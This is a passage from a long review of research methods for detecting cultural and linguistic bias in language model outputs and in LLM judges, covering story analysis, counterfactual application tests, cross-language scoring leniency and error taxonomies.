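The researchers first counted words to see where the stories differed. "Heart" was the most common word overall. Stories for Palestine used "tree" and "stand" unusually often, and the trees were all olive trees. The researchers then looked at the words that followed "stand". Palestinian characters stood together, stood firm or stood up for something, while in the Norwegian stories the word usually just described posture.

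Close reading revealed a similarity that the word counts could not show. In most of the stories read closely, someone lives in or returns to a small town or village and solves a problem there by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. In the American stories, the main character typically comes back from a stressful job in the city. In the Norwegian ones, a young woman often meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In a Ghanaian story, the heroine organises a festival because the young people are absorbed in their phones.

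The Norwegian stories show that cultural markers can be misleading. A count of Norwegian words would make these stories look well adapted, because they contain fjords and characters called Freya and Astrid. But Rettberg and Wigers point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today. The plot is also nearly the opposite of Norway's best-known folktales, in which Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

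This is more direct evidence of a shared plot than the overlap in four-word sequences, but less systematic. The researchers read the stories for four countries closely and sampled others, but did not count how many of the 11,800 stories followed the plot. They found some exceptions, such as Indian stories in which the main character leaves the village to get an education. Hedderich and colleagues' stories about farmers, which came from the same model, also differed in plot. The Kansas farmer more often faced a storm, and the Kenyan farmer often lacked rain.

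Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that the prompt may also be partly responsible. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want a story about being Norwegian, which makes heritage an obvious theme. If the prompts had asked for stories about a burglary in Oslo and a burglary in Accra, the two might have been quite different.

### Repetition without a cultural prompt

Models also repeat themselves when the prompt doesn't mention a culture. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four newer models: a small OLMo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompts were all variations on "Write a story", and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words.

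| Word | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% |
| keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |

More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

A name that recurs in most of a model's stories about one country, such as Juma in the stories about Kenyan farmers, is therefore weak evidence of cultural bias. A good comparison needs stories with no country specified and stories about several other countries, because the stories with no country may themselves resemble one culture more than others. For instance, their clockmakers, innkeepers and blacksmiths suggest an idealised pre-industrial village.

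Hamilton and Mimno also looked for the source of the repetition in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction or had adult content. The researchers suspect that training steers models away from such material and towards a small group of safe stories, but they haven't tested this. Whatever the cause, a model can repeat a detail that is rare in its training data. So GPT-4o-mini's olive trees and fjords may not be typical of its training texts about Palestine or Norway.

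### Stereotypes

Bhatt and colleagues also checked whether the cultural markers they found were stereotypes. They compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes that language models generated and people rated. Its offensiveness scores run from −1 (not offensive) through 0 (neutral) to 5 (most offensive). For each of 61 countries, GPT-4o-mini's markers included at least one word from the dataset. The average score of these words was positive for 19 countries, mainly in Africa and West Asia, and zero or negative for the other 42.

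This finding is less serious than it sounds, because the averages cover only the markers that also appear in SeeGULL. These were less than 2% of the markers even for Australia, the country with the largest overlap. The ten highest averages are all multiples of one third, such as 3.667 for Syria and 2.667 for Bangladesh, so they could each come from a single word with three ratings. The published examples are "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia.

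A matching word may also be harmless in context. A story about kindness can include a beggar without insulting Bangladeshis, and "violent" might describe a storm. It is still worth reading the children's stories for Syrians to find out why "violent" is unusually common in them.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) count characters' traits instead of single words, which avoids some of these problems. They had small models write short stories about characters of different genders, races and religions, set in 87 kinds of place. Another language model listed each character's main traits, and a program merged traits with similar meanings. The framework then reported the traits associated with a group, except those that are true of the group by definition.

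It found hundreds of associations for every group, including some that a ready-made list of stereotypes might not contain, such as one between Black characters and entrepreneurship. But the number depended heavily on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.2 3B produced 277 associations for women and 167 for men. When the prompt asked for difficulties and discouraged happy endings, the numbers rose to 524 and 329, and traits such as "struggles to communicate" became more common for Asian characters.

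Many of these associations may be spurious or trivial. The framework tests each trait at the 5% level, and its criteria don't correct for the number of traits tested. To count as distinctive of a group, a trait also only has to be more common in that group than in the group where it is rarest. With four racial groups, the same trait can therefore count as distinctive of three of them. In legal settings, for example, "anxious" was among the strongest associations for both white and Asian characters. The results are better treated as hypotheses to test on new stories.

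### What local readers notice

Neither words nor traits show whether a story is accurate. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked people from India to read stories set in places they knew. Discussions and surveys with 24 participants produced seven categories of error:

- Cultural inaccuracies, such as a wedding guest wearing a mundavalya, an ornament for the bride and groom.
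- Unlikely scenarios, such as a whole city decorating its streets for one wedding.
- Clichés, such as filter coffee in every South Indian household.
- Oversimplifications, such as "Kolkata fish curry" instead of the name of a dish.
- Factual errors, such as a desert at the edge of Jodhpur.
- Linguistic errors, such as using the word for an uncle to refer to an aunt.
- Logical errors, such as a temple priest called Father Thomas.

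Pattern mining could easily find that filter coffee is common in stories about South India, but recognising this as a cliché takes a local reader. Some of the other errors may occur only once, so comparing frequencies would not reveal them.

In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places each read five stories, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the stories. The annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations in the 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

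The error counts include mistakes in spelling, grammar and logic as well as cultural errors. Stories in the languages with the least training data had about four times as many errors as stories in English, but most of the increase came from linguistic errors. They had fewer cultural inaccuracies, 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English, probably because they contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. Stories set in small towns and villages had about one more error than stories set in big cities.

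The number of errors can also make a bland model look good:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per story | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Cultural details per story | 45.7 | 87.1 |
| Share of those details that were wrong | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| How relatable readers found the stories (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Llama made fewer errors per story, but only because it included about half as many cultural details. Gemini got a larger share of its details right, and readers found its stories more relatable.

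Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the models made these errors because they didn't know the facts. They turned the errors into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands, and people from the relevant places checked them. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. The models did about as well on questions based on errors from their own stories. So a model often gets a detail wrong in a story even though it can give the right answer when asked directly.

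This shows that a high score on a quiz about a culture doesn't guarantee accurate stories. Ignorance may still matter, because some questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, which a model can guess, and a question draws attention to a detail that a story mentions only in passing.

The study's figure of 5.4 errors per story is hard to judge without a baseline of human-written stories. Only one person marked each story, and readers probably disagree about what is a cliché or an unlikely event. They might also find several errors in a story by an Indian author from another state.

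### Changing one detail of an application

Unequal treatment requires a different method, because counting words can't show why a model made a decision. Suppose a model rejects loan applications with spelling mistakes more often than others. A mining program will correctly report that spelling mistakes are more common among the rejected applications. But the applicants who make these mistakes may also have lower incomes, and the model may be basing its decisions only on income.

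One way to test whether spelling mistakes affect how a model judges a loan application is to write two versions of the same application, one with mistakes and one without. The income, credit score and loan size stay the same. If the model consistently prefers the version without mistakes, the difference in spelling must be the cause.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. Their method works as follows:

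1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might influence a decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of many applications, which should differ only in the proposed detail. A third model checks the pairs. It rejected 42% of the proposed details because the versions also differed in other ways.
3. The model under investigation decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
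4. A statistical test shows whether one version does better more often than chance would explain, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of details tested.
5. An LLM judge reads the explanations. If more than 30% of those for the changed decisions give the detail as a reason, the method drops it, because the aim is to find biases that the model's stated reasoning doesn't reveal.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two decisions differ. If b pairs favour one version and c favour the other, the test statistic is

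χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs of loan applications. It approves only the formal version in 70 pairs and only the casual version in 30. The approval rates differ by 4 percentage points, and χ² is 1,600 / 100 = 16. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 16,000 times. If the two versions came from 2,000 unrelated applicants and the model approved about half of them, a gap of at least 4 points would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions in a pair describe the same finances, so differences between applicants can't obscure the effect.

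The researchers tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on between 1,336 and 2,500 applications per task. These were some of the effects they found:

| Change | Decision | Model | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 points |
| Female instead of male applicant | Admission | QwQ-32B | +6.0 points |
| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
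| Formal instead of casual language | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
| Spanish language skills | Hiring | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Minority instead of majority religion | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 points |

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application from a Caucasian janitor with a stated income of $156,564, and its reasoning described the income as suspiciously high for a janitor. When the janitor was African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as strong. Either explanation would probably seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

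Every gender bias the method reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias it reported favoured the minority group. A model's stories can still contain stereotypes about the same groups, so favourable bias and stereotyping do not predict each other.

The studies of stories also changed the input, using prompts that differed only in the nationality or the characters, so they can show that naming a nationality causes a model to use different words. But a user who asks for a story for an Indian child probably wants some of those differences, so it isn't clear which are faults. By contrast, two loan applicants with identical finances should get the same decision, so any effect of ethnicity is unequal treatment. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not, and leave users to decide whether less clear-cut effects, such as a preference for formal language,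 are a problem.

The causal claim is reliable only if each edit changes nothing except the attribute being tested. In one example, the version of a CV with Spanish also added a qualification, experience of translating documents. A follow-up test suggested that Spanish helped more than languages in general, but a name or a language can still signal several things, such as ethnicity and social class. The experiment therefore shows that the edit changed the decision, but not which part of the edit mattered.

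The method also misses some biases. When the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject certain applicants, the method detected 34 of 40 such instructions. In five repeated runs on loan decisions by a smaller Gemma model, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. It tests only biases that have been proposed, and it excludes those that a model mentions in its reasoning. It reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, largely because the model's reasoning mentioned most of the demographic details.

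### The same question in six languages

People can also get worse advice because of the language they use. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, education and business, without mentioning any culture. They gave the requests to five small and medium-sized open models in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in the other three languages.

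To check whether the judge preferred some languages to others, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the language in which the judge read them doesn't explain the gap. But the published check covers only these two languages, and judges may overlook cultural errors in any language.

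The language also affected the content. The researchers translated the answers into English and had the judge assign each to one of six cultures, such as Indian, Chinese or Latin American. The judge usually chose the culture that matched the original language. This suggests that someone who asks for business advice in Hindi will tend to get an answer that assumes an Indian setting.

The size of this effect is uncertain, because the judge had to put every answer into one of the six categories, even if it contained almost nothing cultural. The judge may also have recognised traces of the original language in the translation. An Indian setting is often useful to someone who writes in Hindi, though not to a Hindi speaker who runs a shop in London. Whether it counts as bias depends on where the user lives, which wasn't in the prompts.

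## Can LLM judges recognise cultural errors and treat languages equally?

Several findings about cultural bias depend on an LLM judge, including the finding that advice is worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. These findings are reliable only if the judge notices cultural errors and applies the same standard in every language, and judges often do neither. In a 2026 test, no judge caught more than 48% of the errors that local readers had found. Other researchers have shown that judges can give the same text quite different scores in different languages.

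### Thin and thick errors

Some cultural errors are factual. For example, a model mentioned an undergraduate degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university that doesn't offer one, which anyone could check. Other errors are harder to look up. In a story set in Indonesia, a model used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. An Indonesian city could smell of jasmine, but Indonesian readers tend to associate the scent with funerals and spirits, so it gives the scene the wrong mood.

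Both examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a dataset for testing whether LLM judges can find cultural errors. Wrong facts are "thin" errors, while wrong connotations, poor fit and missing context are "thick" ones. The idea comes from Rida Qadri and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for "thick evaluations" of how AI represents cultures. They built on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", a way of explaining what an action means to the people involved.

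JuICE has five categories of cultural error, and only the first is thin:

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A fact | The degree in environmental science |
| Incoherence | Real things that don't go together | A pizza cone filled with capcay, a stir-fry in a watery sauce |
| Specificity | A claim that is too broad or too narrow | Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites |
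| Connotation | Symbolic or emotional meaning | Jasmine as a sign of peace |
| Missingness | Essential context is absent | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism |

Linguistic errors can also be thin, such as a grammatical mistake, or thick, such as an unnatural tone. The boundary isn't always clear. An error in the list of religions counts as thick, although anyone could check that list too, since Indonesia officially recognises six religions.

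Automatic fact-checking is a poor way to find these errors. The JuICE researchers had a model extract 15,134 cultural claims from responses and check them against Wikipedia or Google results. When they treated every unsupported claim as an error, the F1 score was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. In 2,122 sentences, Google results supported a claim although native speakers had marked the passage as wrong. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but presented it as grief for the dead, which is much too narrow.

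### How people and models found the errors

JuICE contains 1,050 responses about four countries. It has 150 about the United States, all in English, and 300 each about South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, half in English and half in the main local language. Three models wrote the responses, which are stories, creative ideas and how-to advice. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't dominate the results.

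The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, who worked in two stages:

1. Two native speakers read each response independently, marked the passages they thought were wrong and explained why. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same.
2. Native speakers then checked these passages. If a person had found the error, the other annotator checked it. If a model had found it, both annotators did. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed.

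This produced 7,470 error spans, the exact passages that contain the errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of those people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. People therefore focused more on thick errors than either model did, though only slightly more than Gemini.

However, the models marked more errors in total. People marked an average of 2.3 per response, while GPT-5.1 marked 3.3 and Gemini 4.9. The native speakers accepted most of the models' suggestions. The final dataset has about seven errors per response, so people must have recognised many of them only after a model pointed them out.

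### How many errors do judges catch?

The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. These were the five best:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

A judge's span counted as correct if the number of words it shared with a true span, divided by the number of words in either span, was more than 0.2. If the true span was "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", marking "scent of jasmine" would count (3/9), but marking only "jasmine" would not (1/9).

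The Gemini and GPT models may have an advantage here, because earlier versions helped to find the errors. The researchers therefore also scored the judges on only the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, at 48%. No judge had an F1 above 0.26 on this subset, but that figure is probably too low, because a judge would apparently lose precision for correctly marking an error that only a model had found.

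Recall also depended on the kind of error. The table shows the range among the six best judges on the full dataset.

| Kind of error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes (thin) | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation (thick) | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity (thick) | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missingness (thick) | 0.19–0.31 |

Missing context may be especially hard to find because no particular words are wrong. But judges also did badly on it when they only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, so difficulty in marking the right words can't be the only reason. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the sentences with errors, though it was 85% accurate overall because most sentences had none.

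Judges also miss many thin errors. Across 14 models, including some smaller regional ones, average recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. The regional models, built for languages such as Korean and Indonesian, didn't beat the best general models even in those languages.

On average, the 14 models had their lowest F1 on the American responses (0.21) and their highest on the Bengali ones (0.42). This doesn't mean that they know Bangladesh better than the United States, because the mix of errors differed. Almost 70% of the errors people found in the American responses were thick, compared with 36% in the Bengali ones, which contained many language mistakes.

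All of these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

### Do people agree any better?

People also disagree about culture, which could make a low score look worse than it is. JuICE measured agreement on how to categorise 191 errors. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 between people and 0.56 between people and the model that assigned the categories. The model agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other, but the test only involved sorting errors that somebody had already found, so a judge could do well on it and still fail to notice most errors.

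In the second stage of the annotation, which is more informative, native speakers agreed with 64% of the errors that another person had found in the American responses and 87% in the Bengali ones, with the other groups in between. They agreed more often with the errors that the models had found, accepting 84% to 91% of Gemini's and 86% to 93% of GPT-5.1's. The errors the models found may have been more clear-cut, or people may have found it hard to reject a confident explanation.

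The researchers don't report an F1 score for people, so an F1 of 0.51 doesn't show that judges are half as good as people. A person's score might well be low, because someone reading alone would miss many of the errors that the models pointed out. But disagreement between people can't explain the judges' low recall on the errors that people found. A native speaker marked each of those errors and another confirmed it, yet every judge missed more than half of them.

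The dataset also reflects who the annotators were. In South Korea, 80% of them were 24 or younger, and in Bangladesh 93% were men. Older Koreans or Bangladeshi women might have marked different errors.

### Does it help to explain thick errors to the judge?

The researchers tried adding definitions and example paragraphs for each error category to the prompt. With both, Gemma 4 31B's recall rose from 34.0% to 38.5%, but its precision fell from 59.8% to 52.1%, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Recall improved by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Examples of thin errors alone made the judge worse at finding four of the five kinds of thick error.

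Similar guidance raised the recall of two Gemini models on thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points, but slightly lowered their F1. The guidance seems to make judges mark more passages without making them much better at telling errors from acceptable text. This can still be useful if a local reader checks everything the judge marks. Some of the apparent false positives may also be real errors, because the dataset contains only errors that somebody marked and all the checkers accepted.

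### The same answers in 23 languages

Even a judge that understands two languages equally well might be more lenient in one of them. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using English questions and answers and their professional translations into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, also scored them.

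The LLM judges gave the answers an average score of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Languages with fewer web pages generally received higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. They are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for the best current models.

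"Lower-resource" is also relative here. All 23 languages have at least a moderate amount of data, and the study didn't include languages such as Swahili or Yoruba.

Model uncertainty may explain the higher scores, since languages in which the underlying models assigned the text lower probability tended to score higher. But within a single language, lower-probability answers sometimes scored higher and sometimes lower, and the language still helped to predict the score after the researchers had accounted for probability.

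Another possible reason is that the judges overlook faults in Hindi answers. The researchers scored only the worse answer from each pair in their source material, so a judge that misses faults in Hindi would give those answers higher scores even if it isn't more generous to good ones. Scoring the better answers too would help show whether judges are lenient towards Hindi in general or just worse at spotting problems in it.

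### Why high pairwise accuracy can hide the problem

Researchers often validate a judge by checking how often it prefers the better of two answers. This test can't detect leniency that applies equally to both. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality q plus a bonus b for its language. The difference between a good and a bad answer in the same language is then

(q_good + b) − (q_bad + b) = q_good − q_bad

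In this invented example, a judge scores the same three pairs of answers in English and Hindi and adds 0.5 to every Hindi score. Both answers in a Hindi pair get the bonus, so it never changes which answer wins, but it does change how many answers pass a fixed threshold.

| | English, good | English, bad | Hindi, good | Hindi, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Pair 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
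| Pair 3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The judge always picks the better answer in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. If a company accepts answers that score at least 3, it will accept three of the six English answers but five of the six Hindi ones, including two bad ones.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found a similar problem with a real reward model on questions about safety. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same threshold for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of the two answers accepted this premise. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

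A simple remedy is to subtract each language's average bonus from its scores, which has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. Across the reward models and benchmarks, this reduced the average gap between the languages judged most and least leniently from 33 percentage points to 12. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and because translation changed some answers' scores more than others.

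The correction depends on identifying the language of each answer. The researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a language detector labelled 44% of these texts as English. When they applied the English threshold to the mixed texts, 75% passed, compared with 50% of the texts in either language alone.

Subtracting the average difference between languages also relies on the content being the same in every language. If Hindi answers in ordinary use really are better or worse than English ones, the subtraction will remove that real gap along with the bias. The bonus therefore has to be estimated from translations or from answers that people have rated.

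### English against another language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied pairwise judging instead. They asked seven models to choose between the correct answer and a wrong one for 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 other languages.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them scored close to chance. The gap between English and other languages was smaller for mathematics and engineering than for subjects like psychology and business. The questions tested knowledge, so these results don't show how well the judges would assess a story or a piece of advice.

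The researchers also had the judges compare an English answer with one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. They measured bias as

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

For example, if a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 80% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 10 percentage points. A judge whose only weakness was poor knowledge of the subject would be wrong equally often in both cases, so its preference would be zero.

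When questions were in English, the judges usually preferred English answers. When they were in another language, the preference depended on the judge. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still preferred English answers for almost every language, while M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically for multilingual judging, nearly always preferred answers in the question's language.

Predictability only partly explains the judges' preference for some languages over others. The judges tended to prefer answers that were more predictable to them, but the correlation was only moderate. Language still affected their choice between equally predictable answers, particularly for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

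### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measured different things. A judge can score a Hindi answer generously on its own and still prefer an English answer when it sees the two together. Aya Expanse, which was a judge in both studies, seems to do this. Its average score for identical answers was 4.32 in Hindi and 3.84 in English, yet it usually chose English answers in direct comparisons.

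This is still surprising, because if the judge simply added a bonus to Hindi answers, those answers should win more of these comparisons. The bonus apparently doesn't carry over to them. The material may also matter, since one study used long chatbot answers, each the worse of a pair, and the other used short exam answers.

Studies of pointwise scores conflict more clearly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several 2025 papers in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages, the opposite of the result with 23 languages. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 tended to score too generously when people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages.

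The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judge, the languages and the texts. Jain and Chopra found that answers to requests for advice scored lower in Hindi and Hebrew. If their judge also scored these languages too high, the real gap in quality would be larger than they reported, and if it scored them too low, the gap would be smaller.

### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

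In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) tested whether a judge ranks models consistently across three related languages. Six models wrote customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same set of industries and problems. GPT-5 mini then judged 100 conversations per model in each language.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

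τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For grammar, readability and fluency, τ was at least 0.70 between any two of the three languages. For coherence, which is how well a conversation holds together, it was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal concluded that judges can't reliably assess coherence in a new language without separate calibration.

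But the published average scores don't support this. For coherence, 13 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order in Estonian and Hungarian, one is in the opposite order, and one is tied, which gives a τ of 12/15, or 0.80. Unless Chung and Freienthal calculated the correlation from something other than these averages, either the correlation or the averages must be wrong.

Another part of the study gives better evidence of instability. There, the judge had to work out from each conversation which settings had produced it. Its success rate with Claude Sonnet 4's conversations was 0.45 in Estonian, 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. Even here, the judge may not be at fault, because the models wrote new conversations in each language and Claude may have followed its instructions better in Hungarian. Translations of the same conversations would be a fairer test of the judge.

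### Few researchers check their judges in other languages

The survey of multilingual judging shows how little research exists on the topic. It covers the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology papers, up to November 2025. A search of titles and abstracts found 650 papers that mentioned both language models and judging. Only 49 of them also mentioned low-resource or multilingual settings, and the researchers kept 33 after reading them.

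The 5% figure may slightly understate the share of papers on LLM judges that deal with such settings, because the researchers read the 49 papers and removed the irrelevant ones but didn't do the same for the 650. The search would also miss a paper that named a language, such as Nepali, without calling it low-resource. Still, even if all 49 were relevant, the share would be less than 8%.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but the comparison sometimes left out languages the judge was used in. One group built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those used the judge in low-resource languages. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

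The few direct comparisons suggest that these checks are necessary. In one study of Indian languages, the average kappa between people and the judge was 0.49 for pairwise choices but only 0.31 for scores. In another study, judges assessed the same content in 25 languages, and their verdicts agreed across languages with a kappa of only about 0.3.

### What a validation set for a new culture must contain

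A researcher who wants to use a judge in a new culture needs labels from that culture, because error rates measured elsewhere may not apply. The validation set should contain:

- A random sample of the outputs that the judge will assess, from every model in the comparison and in each language that people will use. It must include texts without errors, or there will be no way to measure false alarms.
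- Marks and explanations from at least two local readers per text, made before they see any model's suggestions. The readers should differ in age, region and religion where these matter, and the researcher should record who they are. Passages that only one reader considers wrong are worth keeping under a separate label, since some disagreements about culture are real.
- Thick errors as well as thin ones, including missing context. The readers therefore need to see the whole response and the request behind it, not just isolated sentences.
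- Good and bad answers with human scores, if the judge will use a threshold. Translations of some of them into a language where people have already tested the judge would show whether it is more lenient in one language. If users mix languages, the set needs mixed texts too.

The set also has to be large enough to measure recall for each important kind of error. Chung and Freienthal suggest about 100 expert-labelled examples in the target language, which is a reasonable start but may contain very few errors of a particular kind. If a judge catches about 30% of connotation errors, for instance, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 such errors. If only one response in five contains one, local readers would have to read about 400 responses to find 80.

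## What have these methods shown about failures at tasks?

Many tasks have a right answer, so failures at them are easier to count than cultural errors, but a count doesn't explain them. A model that gets 30 of 100 maths problems wrong may be bad at arithmetic, misread the questions, or put correct answers in the wrong format. Pattern mining can reveal such a fault if it affects the wording of the model's answers, as when a model with an agreeable persona told readers what they believed. Researchers have also tried two more general ways to organise failures. One has an LLM judge explain each wrong answer and then groups the explanations. The other groups tasks by which models fail them, without looking at the answers.

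### Asking a judge what went wrong

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a judge explain thousands of wrong answers. Their method, ErrorMap, works as follows:

1. The judge receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence.
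3. It identifies the first major error, since later errors often follow from it, and writes a summary and a short label.
4. A language model reads a batch of up to 500 labels and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises them as it reads further batches, then checks the final list for overlaps.
5. It assigns each label to one category. The program can repeat steps 4 and 5 within a category to create subcategories.

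One problem asked for all the positive whole numbers that solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solution is 10, 10 and 1, in any of three orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orders in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". A benchmark would record only a failure at maths, although the model had done most of the maths correctly.

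### The most common errors

The researchers applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, which covered subjects such as maths, medicine and programming. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total, and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The resulting list, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. These were the most common:

| Category | Meaning | Share of errors |
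|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Leaves out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mistakes one thing for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Gets a calculation wrong | 8.5% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that researchers have paid little attention to the top two failures. They found hardly any earlier work on omissions outside research on document retrieval. Omissions deserve more attention because an incomplete answer can be entirely true, which makes the fault hard for a user to notice.

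Some of these omissions may not matter to users, though. When asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o correctly named the drug's active ingredient and explained what the drug does. It failed because the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients. Many people asking this question would probably have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

The shares also depend on the choice of datasets. On three difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of the total and missing elements only 8%. The researchers estimate that about 44% of the errors on these benchmarks had little to do with reasoning, but half of those were computation errors. If calculation counts as part of mathematical reasoning, the figure falls to about 22%. Many of the 83 models are also old, so newer ones may fail in different proportions.

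### How reliable are the labels?

The researchers checked most of the labels with another language model, Qwen2.5 72B. Given an error, its assigned category and a random alternative, Qwen chose the assigned category about 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would be right half the time and, with 17 categories, the most similar alternative comes up in only one of 16 comparisons on average. Qwen also accepted about 91% of the judge's explanations, but accepting a plausible explanation is easier than finding the right one.

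A better test is whether the judge gives the same explanation when the prompt changes. The researchers reworded the prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. The two labels named different errors in 25 pairs, and the other pairs mostly differed in how specific or complete the labels were.

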